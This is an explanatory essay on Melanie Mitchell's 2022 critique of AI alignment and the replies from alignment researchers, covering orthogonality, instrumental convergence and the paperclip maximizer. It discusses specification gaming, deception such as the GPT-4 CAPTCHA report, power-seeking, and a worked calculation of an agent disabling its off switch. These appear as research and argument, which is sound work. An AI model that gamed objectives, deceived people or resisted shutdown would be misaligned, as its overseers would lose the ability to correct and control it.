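# Melanie Mitchell's 2022 critique of AI alignment, and how alignment researchers answered it

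## What did Mitchell argue, and against what?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend or value. Some alignment researchers most fear that a machine far more intelligent than any human will pursue a goal its makers stated badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained this fear at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and computer scientists have disagreed ever since about whether it is based on a sound idea of intelligence.

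Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, whose website lists her research as conceptual abstraction and analogy-making. She also wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), a book for general readers. On 13 December 2022, Quanta Magazine published her column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* In it she makes a modest claim, that nobody yet knows how to teach human values to machines, and a much larger one, that the people who fear a misaligned superintelligence misunderstand intelligence itself.

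### The argument she attacks

Mitchell does not number the steps of the case for worry. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. An entity is intelligent to the extent that, going by what it has perceived, it picks actions likely to achieve its objectives.
2. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis).
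3. Agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. Researchers will build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.
5. Therefore, if people specify its goal badly, catastrophe follows.

The definition of intelligence comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces it from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled, to the modern rule that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. Early AI researchers needed a notion of intelligence to build on and adopted this one. The result was what Russell calls the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." Nothing in the definition requires common sense, a sense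 of self or a culture. Mitchell fairly remarks that Bostrom never defined intelligence precisely and in effect relied on the same idea. His closest approximation to a definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lays out both of his theses, is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general."

Mitchell quotes that paper's statement of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible machine. He allows some weak constraints: a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Otherwise, he thinks any combination is possible, so a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in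 any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. Bostrom doesn't say whether this man is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

Bostrom limits the thesis in a footnote that matters a good deal for Mitchell's column. The thesis concerns only which combinations are logically possible. He writes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

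Bostrom argues for instrumental convergence from what would help a machine achieve a future goal. The machine is more likely to succeed if it still exists when the time comes, so it has a reason to go on existing even if it places no value on its own existence. It is also more likely to succeed if it still wants the same thing later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its goals. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal. A modest goal does not obviously limit how many resources a machine would use. One that had to make only 32 paper clips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, provided that checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to behave this way, and he grants that competition among equally powerful agents complicates the thesis. Mitchell's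 summary is somewhat firmer, saying that an intelligent agent "will" act this way, though she keeps the condition that the behavior must serve the final goal.

Her illustration is the paperclip maximizer. Someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine uses its brilliance and creativity to gain power and control, ends up with all the world's resources, and turns them into paper clips. Humanity dies out, though the machine has done exactly what its makers asked. Bostrom had used the example well before the book. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine then resists every attempt to correct it. Mitchell leaves out the resistance, which matters because it explains why the makers cannot simply notice the error and fix it.

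Her summary also gives little attention to the premise that an early superintelligence would be able to take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Gregor Betz (2017) lists this premise separately in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a map of the book's reasoning, and someone could accept both of Bostrom's theses and still doubt it. Betz also words the conclusion more cautiously than Mitchell does. He reads Bostrom as arguing that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence, and that the explosion is itself only a serious possibility. Mitchell writes that for Bostrom and others the prospect "spells doom" unless alignment succeeds.

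### A correction about timing

Mitchell writes that Bostrom's final assumption was that researchers would "soon" create a superintelligence, but Bostrom says in his book that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near, or on anyone being able to predict its date precisely. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell quote this passage in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their 2016 reply in MIT Technology Review to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers about when superintelligence would arrive and treated their distant answers as a refutation of Bostrom. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years." Dafoe and Russell also point out that Bostrom thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

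Russell said much the same in the year of Mitchell's column. In *If We Succeed* he denies that general-purpose AI is close and calls the breakthroughs it would need "inherently unpredictable." Bostrom's 2003 paper did suggest that, although reaching human-level AI could take a long time, the step from there to superintelligence might take only days. Perhaps the "soon" comes from that suggestion.

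The mistake makes the people Mitchell criticizes look rasher than they were. Without the "soon," they claim that the problem may take so long to solve that work should start before anyone knows when superintelligence will arrive. In her closing paragraph, Mitchell quotes Russell making this point. The mistake doesn't weaken her main objection, which would apply equally to a superintelligence three centuries away.

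### From "Do What I Mean" to the culture war

Mitchell opens the column by recalling that she learned to program on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, whose operating system had a command spelled DWIM, for "Do What I Mean." When a command produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what she had wanted, which it did surprisingly often. She presents alignment as a modern and larger version of the same problem, in which people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and want them to do what was meant.

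Mitchell then gives two anecdotes. In the first, a researcher grew suspicious of an image classifier that was doing too well, and found that it was ignoring the images. The files for different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times, and the program was sorting them by how long each took to open. In the second, a programmer wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backward.

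Neither story is in dispute, and alignment researchers collect such examples. Victoria Krakovna's master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes the Roomba, and Boing Boing's selection from the list includes a classifier that inferred image labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive. Krakovna uses "specification gaming" for solutions that satisfy the literal objective but not the designer's intent. Mitchell and the people she criticizes therefore start from the same evidence but disagree about how far it generalizes. She reports, without yet objecting, that the alignment community sees "a darker side" in such stories and takes them as small previews of an existential risk. She adds that dozens of institutes have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem.

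Mitchell then says there is little overlap between people who worry mainly about job loss, bias, privacy violations and misinformation and people who worry about superintelligence. She describes the two groups as being in "something of an AI culture war," in which each thinks the other has its priorities wrong. She does not openly take a side here, although her next comparison is hardly neutral. To many outsiders, she writes, AI alignment looks something like a religion, with revered leaders, "unquestioned doctrine" and a potentially all-powerful enemy.

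Mitchell cites Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was then spending a year at OpenAI, as support. But Aaronson, in his November 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment*, raises the comparison to religion in order to answer it. He concedes that it has some truth, but replies that technological progress happens whether or not anybody believes in it, which is not how religions usually work. He then jokes that if alignment is a religion, it is now big enough to have a "Reform" branch alongside the "Orthodox" one that he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

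Mitchell quotes one of the eight differences Aaronson lists between the Orthodox and Reform camps. Orthodox worriers think almost entirely about a misaligned AI that deceives people while working to destroy them, whereas Reform worriers are at least as concerned about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon, a danger they expect much earlier. Aaronson also writes that the Orthodox fear an AI that goes from harmless-looking to murderous within hours or days, while the Reform camp fears a slow disaster that well-informed people see coming for decades but cannot organize to prevent. Reform researchers want to study existing systems because there is hardly any other way to find out which safety ideas work, but the Orthodox consider the dangers of those systems trivial compared with the ones they fear. Reform thinkers also doubt how much an AI could do by intelligence alone, without a stable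 power supply, access to the physical world and probably some human allies.

Aaronson's post is odd evidence for Mitchell's comparison, because a movement that argues about all this does not have an unquestioned doctrine. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who defended the Orthodox in the comments, also disputed Aaronson's portrait of them. He called half of the eight contrasts unfair to them and the other half lopsided but basically right, and he accepted the one that Mitchell quotes. He guessed that people could use AI to destroy the world perhaps a year before AI could scheme on its own. He put the chance of them doing so in that year at around 5%, and thought the risk from misaligned AI was much higher. On the forum LessWrong, one participant in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* disliked the labels and called them useful only for "enforcing further division."

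At least some people take a middle position in the culture war. Replying to a skeptic in the comments on his own post, Aaronson pointed out that OpenAI had already needed a safety team to keep its systems from producing racist invective, deepfakes and bad medical advice, and he promised projects against misuse within the next year. In slides for a May 2023 talk, also called *Reform AI Alignment*, he presented his own approach alongside AI ethics and AI alignment, and advised people to start wherever they can make progress, whatever their worry.

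### Values, goals and a missing theory

About halfway through the column, Mitchell turns from describing the alignment community to judging its work. Researchers have tried to give machines principles of moral philosophy and have trained language models (AI systems that learn to predict text) on crowdsourced ethical judgments. None of this, she wrote in 2022, had been particularly useful in getting machines to reason about real situations. She repeats difficulties that other writers had raised: people are often irrational, they act against their own values, values change over a lifetime and between generations, and it is unclear whose values a machine should learn. She doubts that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave, can teach machines ideas like kindness or truthfulness, and she argues that machines must first grasp humanlike concepts.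 All of this could be true even if Bostrom were right about everything, because it would mean only that alignment is hard, which alignment researchers readily accept.

Mitchell sees an "even more fundamental problem" in the argument itself. Most discussions, she says, imagine a superintelligence that beats humans at every cognitive task yet lacks humanlike common sense and has no goals or values until people insert them. She replies that human intelligence is bound up with our goals and values, our sense of self, and our social and cultural surroundings, and that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of an intelligence without such ties. She adds that the intuition of a "pure intelligence" has led to many failed predictions in the history of AI, though she names none of them. She suggests it "seems much more likely" that a generally intelligent machine would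 have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

Mitchell draws a broad conclusion from evidence about one species, and whether it holds for machines is the central dispute between her and her critics. Her critique also partly misdescribes the views it targets. Bostrom's superintelligence would have common sense, since his 2003 definition has it far outperforming the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He also didn't claim that people could easily insert goals, as his own footnote shows. The word "inserted" comes from Russell, who wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones "we ourselves have inserted," so the danger didn't depend on a machine spontaneously forming its own. The complaint about insertion therefore fits Russell better than Bostrom, though not perfectly, because Russell was arguing that engineers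 should stop building machines around fixed objectives.

*What does it mean to align AI with human values*, a short forum post that borrows the column's title, is one of the few direct replies to it. The post calls this same passage a "weird misunderstanding" of what the worriers believe, without explaining what the misunderstanding is, but says Mitchell still has a decent grasp of the problem.

Mitchell describes the instrumental convergence thesis accurately enough and uses it to tell the paperclip story, but she offers no separate argument against it. Presumably she thinks it fails along with the rest, since if no machine can be both superintelligent and blindly devoted to paper clips, there is no need to ask how such a machine would protect its resources. Bostrom, however, framed the thesis to cover a wide range of final goals, including ones that are nothing like making paper clips.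 A machine that had picked up its goals from a long upbringing among people would still be better placed to achieve them if it went on existing and had more resources. Her objection could therefore succeed against the orthogonality thesis without weakening the instrumental convergence thesis.

Mitchell ends the column by calling for a broad, scientifically based theory of intelligence. Without a better understanding of what intelligence is and how separable it is from the rest of our lives, she writes, "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution." She asserts this more than she argues for it, and her own second paragraph had offered a serviceable definition of the problem, that machines should do what we mean and not necessarily what we say. Presumably she wants something stricter, an account of what it would be for a machine to mean or value anything. She still views intelligence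 broadly. In *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence*, an April 2026 Santa Fe Institute news item about a working group on human-level AI, she says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks."

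## Can a machine be highly intelligent and still pursue a goal like making paper clips?

Mitchell's main objection takes up one paragraph of her Quanta Magazine column. She had already made it in a 2019 op-ed and a 2021 paper, and those two pieces fill in steps that the column skips. Put together, the argument goes something like this:

1. In humans, intelligence depends on goals, values, a sense of self and a culture.
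2. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that intelligence could exist without them.
3. The same is probably true of any generally intelligent machine.
4. So such a machine would develop its goals through its own upbringing, and people could not easily insert them.
5. Common sense, values and social judgment would develop along with the goals and temper the way the machine pursued them.
6. So nobody needs to fear a superintelligence that turns the world into paper clips.

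The evidence about humans comes mostly from research on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the whole body, not only the brain. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) cites neuroscientists who find rich links between the brain structures that control thought and those that control the senses and movement. She also cites linguists who find that people talk about abstract things largely in physical metaphors. She adds that emotions and "irrational" biases may be part of what makes intelligence possible.

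She is more tentative about machines. According to a summary of one of her talks in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), it would be "too hasty" to treat such features as mere quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. This leaves the idea open without giving much reason to believe it. Psychologists and neuroscientists study creatures that evolved, so they would have found no example of a detached intelligence whether or not engineers could build one. At the end of her own paper, Mitchell lists as an open question how far objectives, emotions and the other parts of human cognition can be separated.

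In her 2019 op-ed, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell responded to Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. She argued that common sense, values and social judgment would hold such a machine back, since general intelligence "cannot exist" without them. Her 2022 column does not repeat this claim, but her argument is reassuring only if the claim is true. If she is right that a machine's goals would grow out of its upbringing, its makers would have less control over those goals, and plenty of people with a normal human upbringing have had terrible goals. Someone could therefore accept the whole 2022 objection and come away more worried than before. Even in the op-ed, Mitchell wrote "I can't prove it" about her belief that general intelligence needs the emotions and biases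 people usually count as shortcomings.

In the op-ed, Mitchell also argues against the assumption that a superintelligence would combine human flexibility with the speed and precision of a computer. She draws on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not." A person's neurons do complex calculations all the time, but the person can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter thought the thinking part of a program might also lack direct access to its own circuits. He had a point, since early chatbots often got long multiplications wrong even though they performed billions of multiplications to produce each word. But a chatbot can write and run a short program, just as a person who is bad at mental arithmetic can use a calculator, so the barrier makes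 little difference to what the whole system can do.

### Two stories about paper clips

In early 2023, forum users discussed *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), an essay against very high estimates of the risk. One of them recommended Mitchell's column as a perspective from outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A MIRI staff member replied that the column was "really bad," mainly because Mitchell attributes to people worried about AI the belief that humans could give a superintelligence any goal they liked. The staff member thought much of the risk exists because nobody has any idea how to do this.

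Mitchell and the commenter agree that people could not easily insert goals into a machine. She sees this as a sign that the worriers have misunderstood intelligence, while the commenter thinks it is a reason to worry. The commenter has the stronger argument on this point, because a builder who cannot choose a machine's goals cannot make sure they are good.

The commenter also called Mitchell's paperclip story a misunderstanding of the original idea, but conceded that it matches the version in Bostrom's book. That concession helps Mitchell a good deal, because it is hard to blame a critic for taking the story from the best-known book on the subject.

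*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* tells a typical version of the story, in which John asks an AI called Mary to fetch as many paper clips as she can. Mary empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin to raise more money, opens factories and eventually turns the Eiffel Tower into paper clips. She also kills everyone, because somebody might switch her off. The problem seems to be John's careless wording.

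According to the historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who told an early version of the story on a mailing list, had in mind a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The wiki's editors now speak of tiny molecular squiggles instead of paper clips, so that readers don't assume someone wanted them. Alignment researchers call John's mistake a failure of outer alignment, because he asked for the wrong thing, and Yudkowsky's case a failure of inner alignment, because the machine ended up with a goal that nobody asked for. His explanation came years later, and Bostrom's 2003 version had already blamed a mistake in designing the goal, so readers had some reason to take the story as one about outer alignment.

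Mitchell's own account of how training works helps show how an accidental goal could arise. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she explains that a language model guesses the next word of a text, and that a separate program then adjusts the connections between its artificial neurons to make the correct word more probable. Nobody writes a goal into the network. The adjustments favor whatever produces good answers during training, and several different internal aims could do that equally well but lead to quite different behavior in new situations. In a roughly similar way, evolution favored people who left descendants, and it produced people who like sugar and use contraception.

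Mitchell's appeal to common sense works well against the story of John and Mary, because a machine clever enough to take over the world's industry would surely know that John didn't want the Eiffel Tower melted down. Her appeal is much weaker against the accidental version, in which the machine has not misunderstood anyone. This kind of training also looks rather like the upbringing Mitchell expects a machine to need.

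### Knowing what people want, and caring about it

In February 2021 Mitchell debated Russell on the Munk Debates podcast, opposing a motion that called the pursuit of true AI a major existential risk. She argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant even when their instructions were incomplete. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she said, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down everything people mean by "good."

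In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Alex Flint thinks the two used "intelligent" to mean different things. Russell meant an ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals. Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and benevolent, which Flint calls "a kind of friendly aliveness." He doesn't think her usage is silly, because people might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent when it is very good at pursuing a rigid and short-sighted goal, yet they happily use the word for a dog or a horse that responds to them. But he doubts that she and Russell really disagreed about powerful machines or their dangers.

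Mitchell and Russell seem to disagree about more than the definition of intelligence. Mitchell claims that nobody will build a machine with the abilities Russell describes unless it also has the judgment she describes. If she is right, there is no danger of the kind Russell fears, however we define intelligence.

A comment under Flint's post comes closer to identifying the flaw in Mitchell's argument. A capable AI might well distinguish what people say from what they mean when they give it instructions. Mitchell seems to assume that it would also examine its own motives and correct any that its makers had not intended. People don't always do this. Someone can discover that his desires differ from the ones his parents wanted him to have, and still keep them.

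Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, had made a similar reply soon after Mitchell's 2021 paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, appeared. In a comment on a forum post of the same title by Eevee (2021), he said the paper had pleasantly surprised him. He agreed that early descriptions of AIs as purely rational were misguided, and found it plausible that future systems would have emotions, cultural biases, a strong sense of self and common sense. But he wrote that none of this directly solves the problem of misaligned goals, because sociopaths have all these traits and nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence. He thought the older arguments for AI risk could survive without describing AIs as purely rational, and said he had tried to restate them that way in his own report. Mitchell's points led Eevee to expect that building a general intelligence would be harder than it had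 seemed, but Eevee added that tying intelligence to emotions might make a machine more dangerous.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, used the same example after Mitchell's 2023 debate. He pointed out that "common sense" covers facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, as well as norms, such as not murdering a friend for his possessions. A high-functioning sociopath knows the norms but doesn't care about them. Byrnes expects AI to turn out like this unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas.

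The example of psychopaths seriously weakens Mitchell's argument, since it shows people with common sense and a human upbringing whose values fail to restrain them. But psychopaths also have cognitive deficits. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who takes these deficits as evidence that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. If Railton is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's sensitivity to moral considerations without also impairing its ability to solve problems. He doesn't say that a superintelligence would have to be moral, but his view would make an immoral one less likely. It is probably the best support available for the step Mitchell left out of her column.

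### Could the machine think better of it?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give a more precise version of the objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept that superintelligence could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but they think the two claims are true only if they use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that outperforms humans in all areas and escapes their control needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The claim about goals holds for instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. Because no single meaning makes both claims true, they argue, the case for existential risk doesn't follow.

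Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. To think of these things, it has to consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then never realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. People revise their goals after thinking about them, and a person raised to count grains of sand could decide to stop.

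In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the machine could certainly question its goal, but would need some standard for judging it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paper clips while it is deciding, so it picks whichever goal will lead to more of them, which is nearly always the one it already has. An exception might arise if a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if the machine agreed to care about ecosystems, and threatened to destroy the machine and its paper clips if it refused. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paper clips.

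Häggström also argues that no thought is beyond the Go program. It can consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. But if "better" means only winning more games to it, it will conclude that the claim is false, just as an intelligent being concludes that the moon isn't made of green cheese.

Someone could object that "better" has an objective meaning, which a very intelligent machine would discover. Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular here, because he assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. For morality to save humanity, he says, there must be objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. Even if they do, the correct morality might not favor human survival.

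Dung argues against the idea that moral knowledge would compel action. Many philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned toward such a view. But according to Dung, this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paper clips, these philosophers would say that it hadn't really made a moral judgment, which Dung says "is not comforting."

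Häggström and Dung show that intelligence need not lead a machine to give up a bad goal. But they assume that the machine already has a definite goal, and Mitchell's point was about how it would acquire one. Häggström discusses a possibility that fits her view better, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goals might change over time and eventually settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Alignment researchers would then have to find out which of those points are good and start the machine somewhere that leads to one. If Mitchell is right about upbringing, they still face an alignment problem, and it is roughly this one.

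### Possible, likely and easy to install

People often run together three different claims about a superintelligence's goals:

- Almost any goal is possible, because nothing in logic or physics prevents a highly intelligent machine from having it.
- Almost any goal is likely, because a machine's intelligence tells us next to nothing about what it will want.
- Almost any goal is easy to install, because engineers could choose one and put it in.

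Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Its name is confusing because "orthogonal" suggests to many readers that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which is a much stronger claim about how likely those combinations are.

Mitchell's objection is strongest against the claim that it is easy to give a machine a goal. Bostrom never made that claim, and the argument for risk is stronger without it. Mitchell's premise is that intelligence and values cannot be separated. If that were true of every possible mind, it would refute the claim that a highly intelligent machine could pursue a goal like making paper clips. But evidence about human brains can't show that it holds for every mind, and her own wording is more careful.

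The argument for risk depends on bad goals being possible and on a substantial chance that developers end up with one. It doesn't depend on all goals being equally likely, or on paper clips in particular. Bostrom's thesis doesn't estimate the chance of a bad goal, so Mitchell could still argue that a machine that learned from human culture might usually pick up tolerable values, especially as nearly all developers would want it to. To make that case, she would need evidence about how machines learn.

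But some existing evidence suggests that machines can pursue silly goals skillfully. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a score that its designers choose. Dung notes that designers can train systems to excel at almost any score, including very silly ones. Systems that play video games have learned to earn points by moving in circles forever, and have done so with great skill. Dung acknowledges that this may not apply to a superintelligence. Nobody knows whether designers could train a machine to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks using just any score, and systems trained by other methods may not have final goals in the same sense.

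### Brilliance without common sense in 2026

In her 2021 paper, Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent without basic humanlike common sense. Five years later, in her Yale Review essay, she describes systems that have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, yet sometimes fail at elementary-school questions. This is usually called "jagged intelligence." One of her examples is a question about how many kiwis a boy has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained irrelevant details like this.

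Those results are old by the standards of the field, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger at mathematics, so the kiwi problem is weak evidence about them. Mitchell's more general observation, that puzzling failures have persisted as the systems improved, has held up better. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

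All this is a problem for her original objection. As she says, people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but the same isn't true of AI systems. She also says that a language model has no body, no conception of itself and no desires of its own. If so, engineers have already produced a great deal of ability without several of the things she thought general intelligence required. Ngo partly anticipated this in 2021. Mitchell had stressed that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and he replied that if chess and Go had turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another commenter objected in 2022 that mathematics is open-ended in a way that board games are not, which is true, but machines have made progress in mathematics anyway.

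Mitchell can answer that jagged systems aren't generally intelligent, and that a machine with the full range of human abilities would still need the other traits that accompany those abilities in humans. This answer is consistent, but it makes her objection less reassuring. Dung points out that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. Similarly, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* warns about AI that can do science and engineering, and such a machine might be hopeless at judging when to be tactful.

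The same unevenness makes the paperclip story less convincing as a description of current AI. A system that fails unpredictably would have trouble carrying out a long plan against human opposition, and language models show no obvious sign of a single overriding goal. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell discusses a proposal to treat these models as cultural technologies, like libraries or the printing press, rather than as individual minds. She suspects that fluent language and the word "intelligence" have misled people about what the models are. But AI agents, unlike libraries, write and run their own code to finish a job, and calling an agent a technology doesn't help anyone predict what it will do when the job goes badly.

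## Would a capable machine seek power and resist being switched off?

Mitchell describes the instrumental convergence thesis in her column without arguing against it. To illustrate the thesis, suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and everything else is worth 0. The agent has a 0.90 chance of finishing if people can switch it off, and a 0.99 chance if it disables the switch first. It therefore disables the switch because doing so improves its chance of finishing, not because it fears death or loves power. The same reasoning applies to almost any task that the agent can't finish while it is off.

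Now suppose the agent also dislikes disobeying people, which lowers the value of disabling the switch by an amount *c*, to 0.99 − *c*. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, so the agent does that if *c* is more than 0.09. Its intelligence and task are the same as before. Its choice depends on what else it values and how strongly, which we can't infer from the instrumental convergence thesis.

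But a slight dislike of disobedience might not be enough. The figure of 0.90 is based on the assumption that people will probably never use the switch. Once somebody is about to press it, the agent is certain to fail if it leaves the switch alone, and may gain as much as 0.99 by disabling it. A penalty of 0.10 could therefore keep the agent obedient all morning and then be too small to stop it when people try to switch it off.

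But a request to stop also carries information. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the machine to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. A machine might likewise infer from an urgent request that carrying on could cause a disaster, and prefer to stop. This helps only if the machine cares about the disaster or about the person asking.

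Engineers could also try to remove the machine's reason to resist being switched off. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but still to collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If pressing a button extends a run from two moves to five and puts more coins within reach, an ordinary agent presses it, while the neutral agent chooses at random, no matter how many coins it would miss.

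### The Munk Debate

Mitchell would object to the premise of this arithmetic, because she doesn't think AI systems value anything. She defended that view in a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then of Meta, argued against it.

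In an interview that The Hub recorded before the debate, Mitchell said that current systems "have no agency of their own" and no desires. She thinks people can't help projecting goals onto anything that talks to them. She also complained that news coverage leaves out how much people are involved in what AI does. One report said that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested hiring someone and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web.

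Bengio told the same interviewer that for almost any goal, "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation." He said that to survive and achieve its goal, an AI might need to control its surroundings, including people, perhaps by pleasing or fooling them. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

Mitchell and Bengio spoke separately, not in reply to each other, and both could be right. Mitchell was describing the systems of 2023 and declined to guess what AI would be like in 500 years, while Bengio was describing future agents. His argument applies to any system that selects actions by whether they lead to some result, even if it has no desires in her sense. A chess program, for example, protects its king without wanting anything. Her point about agency also applies less well now that developers build agents that take a goal from a user, make a plan and carry it out. Staying switched on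 helps such an agent achieve its goal, even though the goal came from the user.

The audience mostly kept its opinions. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% supported the motion beforehand, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. They first reported 61% support, then corrected it to 64%, with 36% opposed. Mitchell and LeCun won because the rules reward the side that gains votes. But nobody knows how many people answered the email, and a three-point shift could easily be noise.

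### What the power-seeking theorems prove

LeCun offered a different reason not to worry. He told The Hub that evolution gave humans and baboons a drive to dominate but gave orangutans none, and that engineers could build machines without it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to settle whether the fear of power-seeking machines depends on imagining that machines have such drives. A later version cites LeCun and Mitchell as suspecting that it does.

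Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount rate γ that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy picks the actions that earn the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

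POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in *s*, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which leads only back to itself, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. More options give the agent more power, so if it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

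The main theorems compare the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, and don't depend on rewards being random. Suppose a machine can end up switched off or in any of three other states, each of the four states has a different reward, and only the final state's reward counts. The rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the machine gets the most reward by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor staying alive even though they are nothing like the game's usual score.

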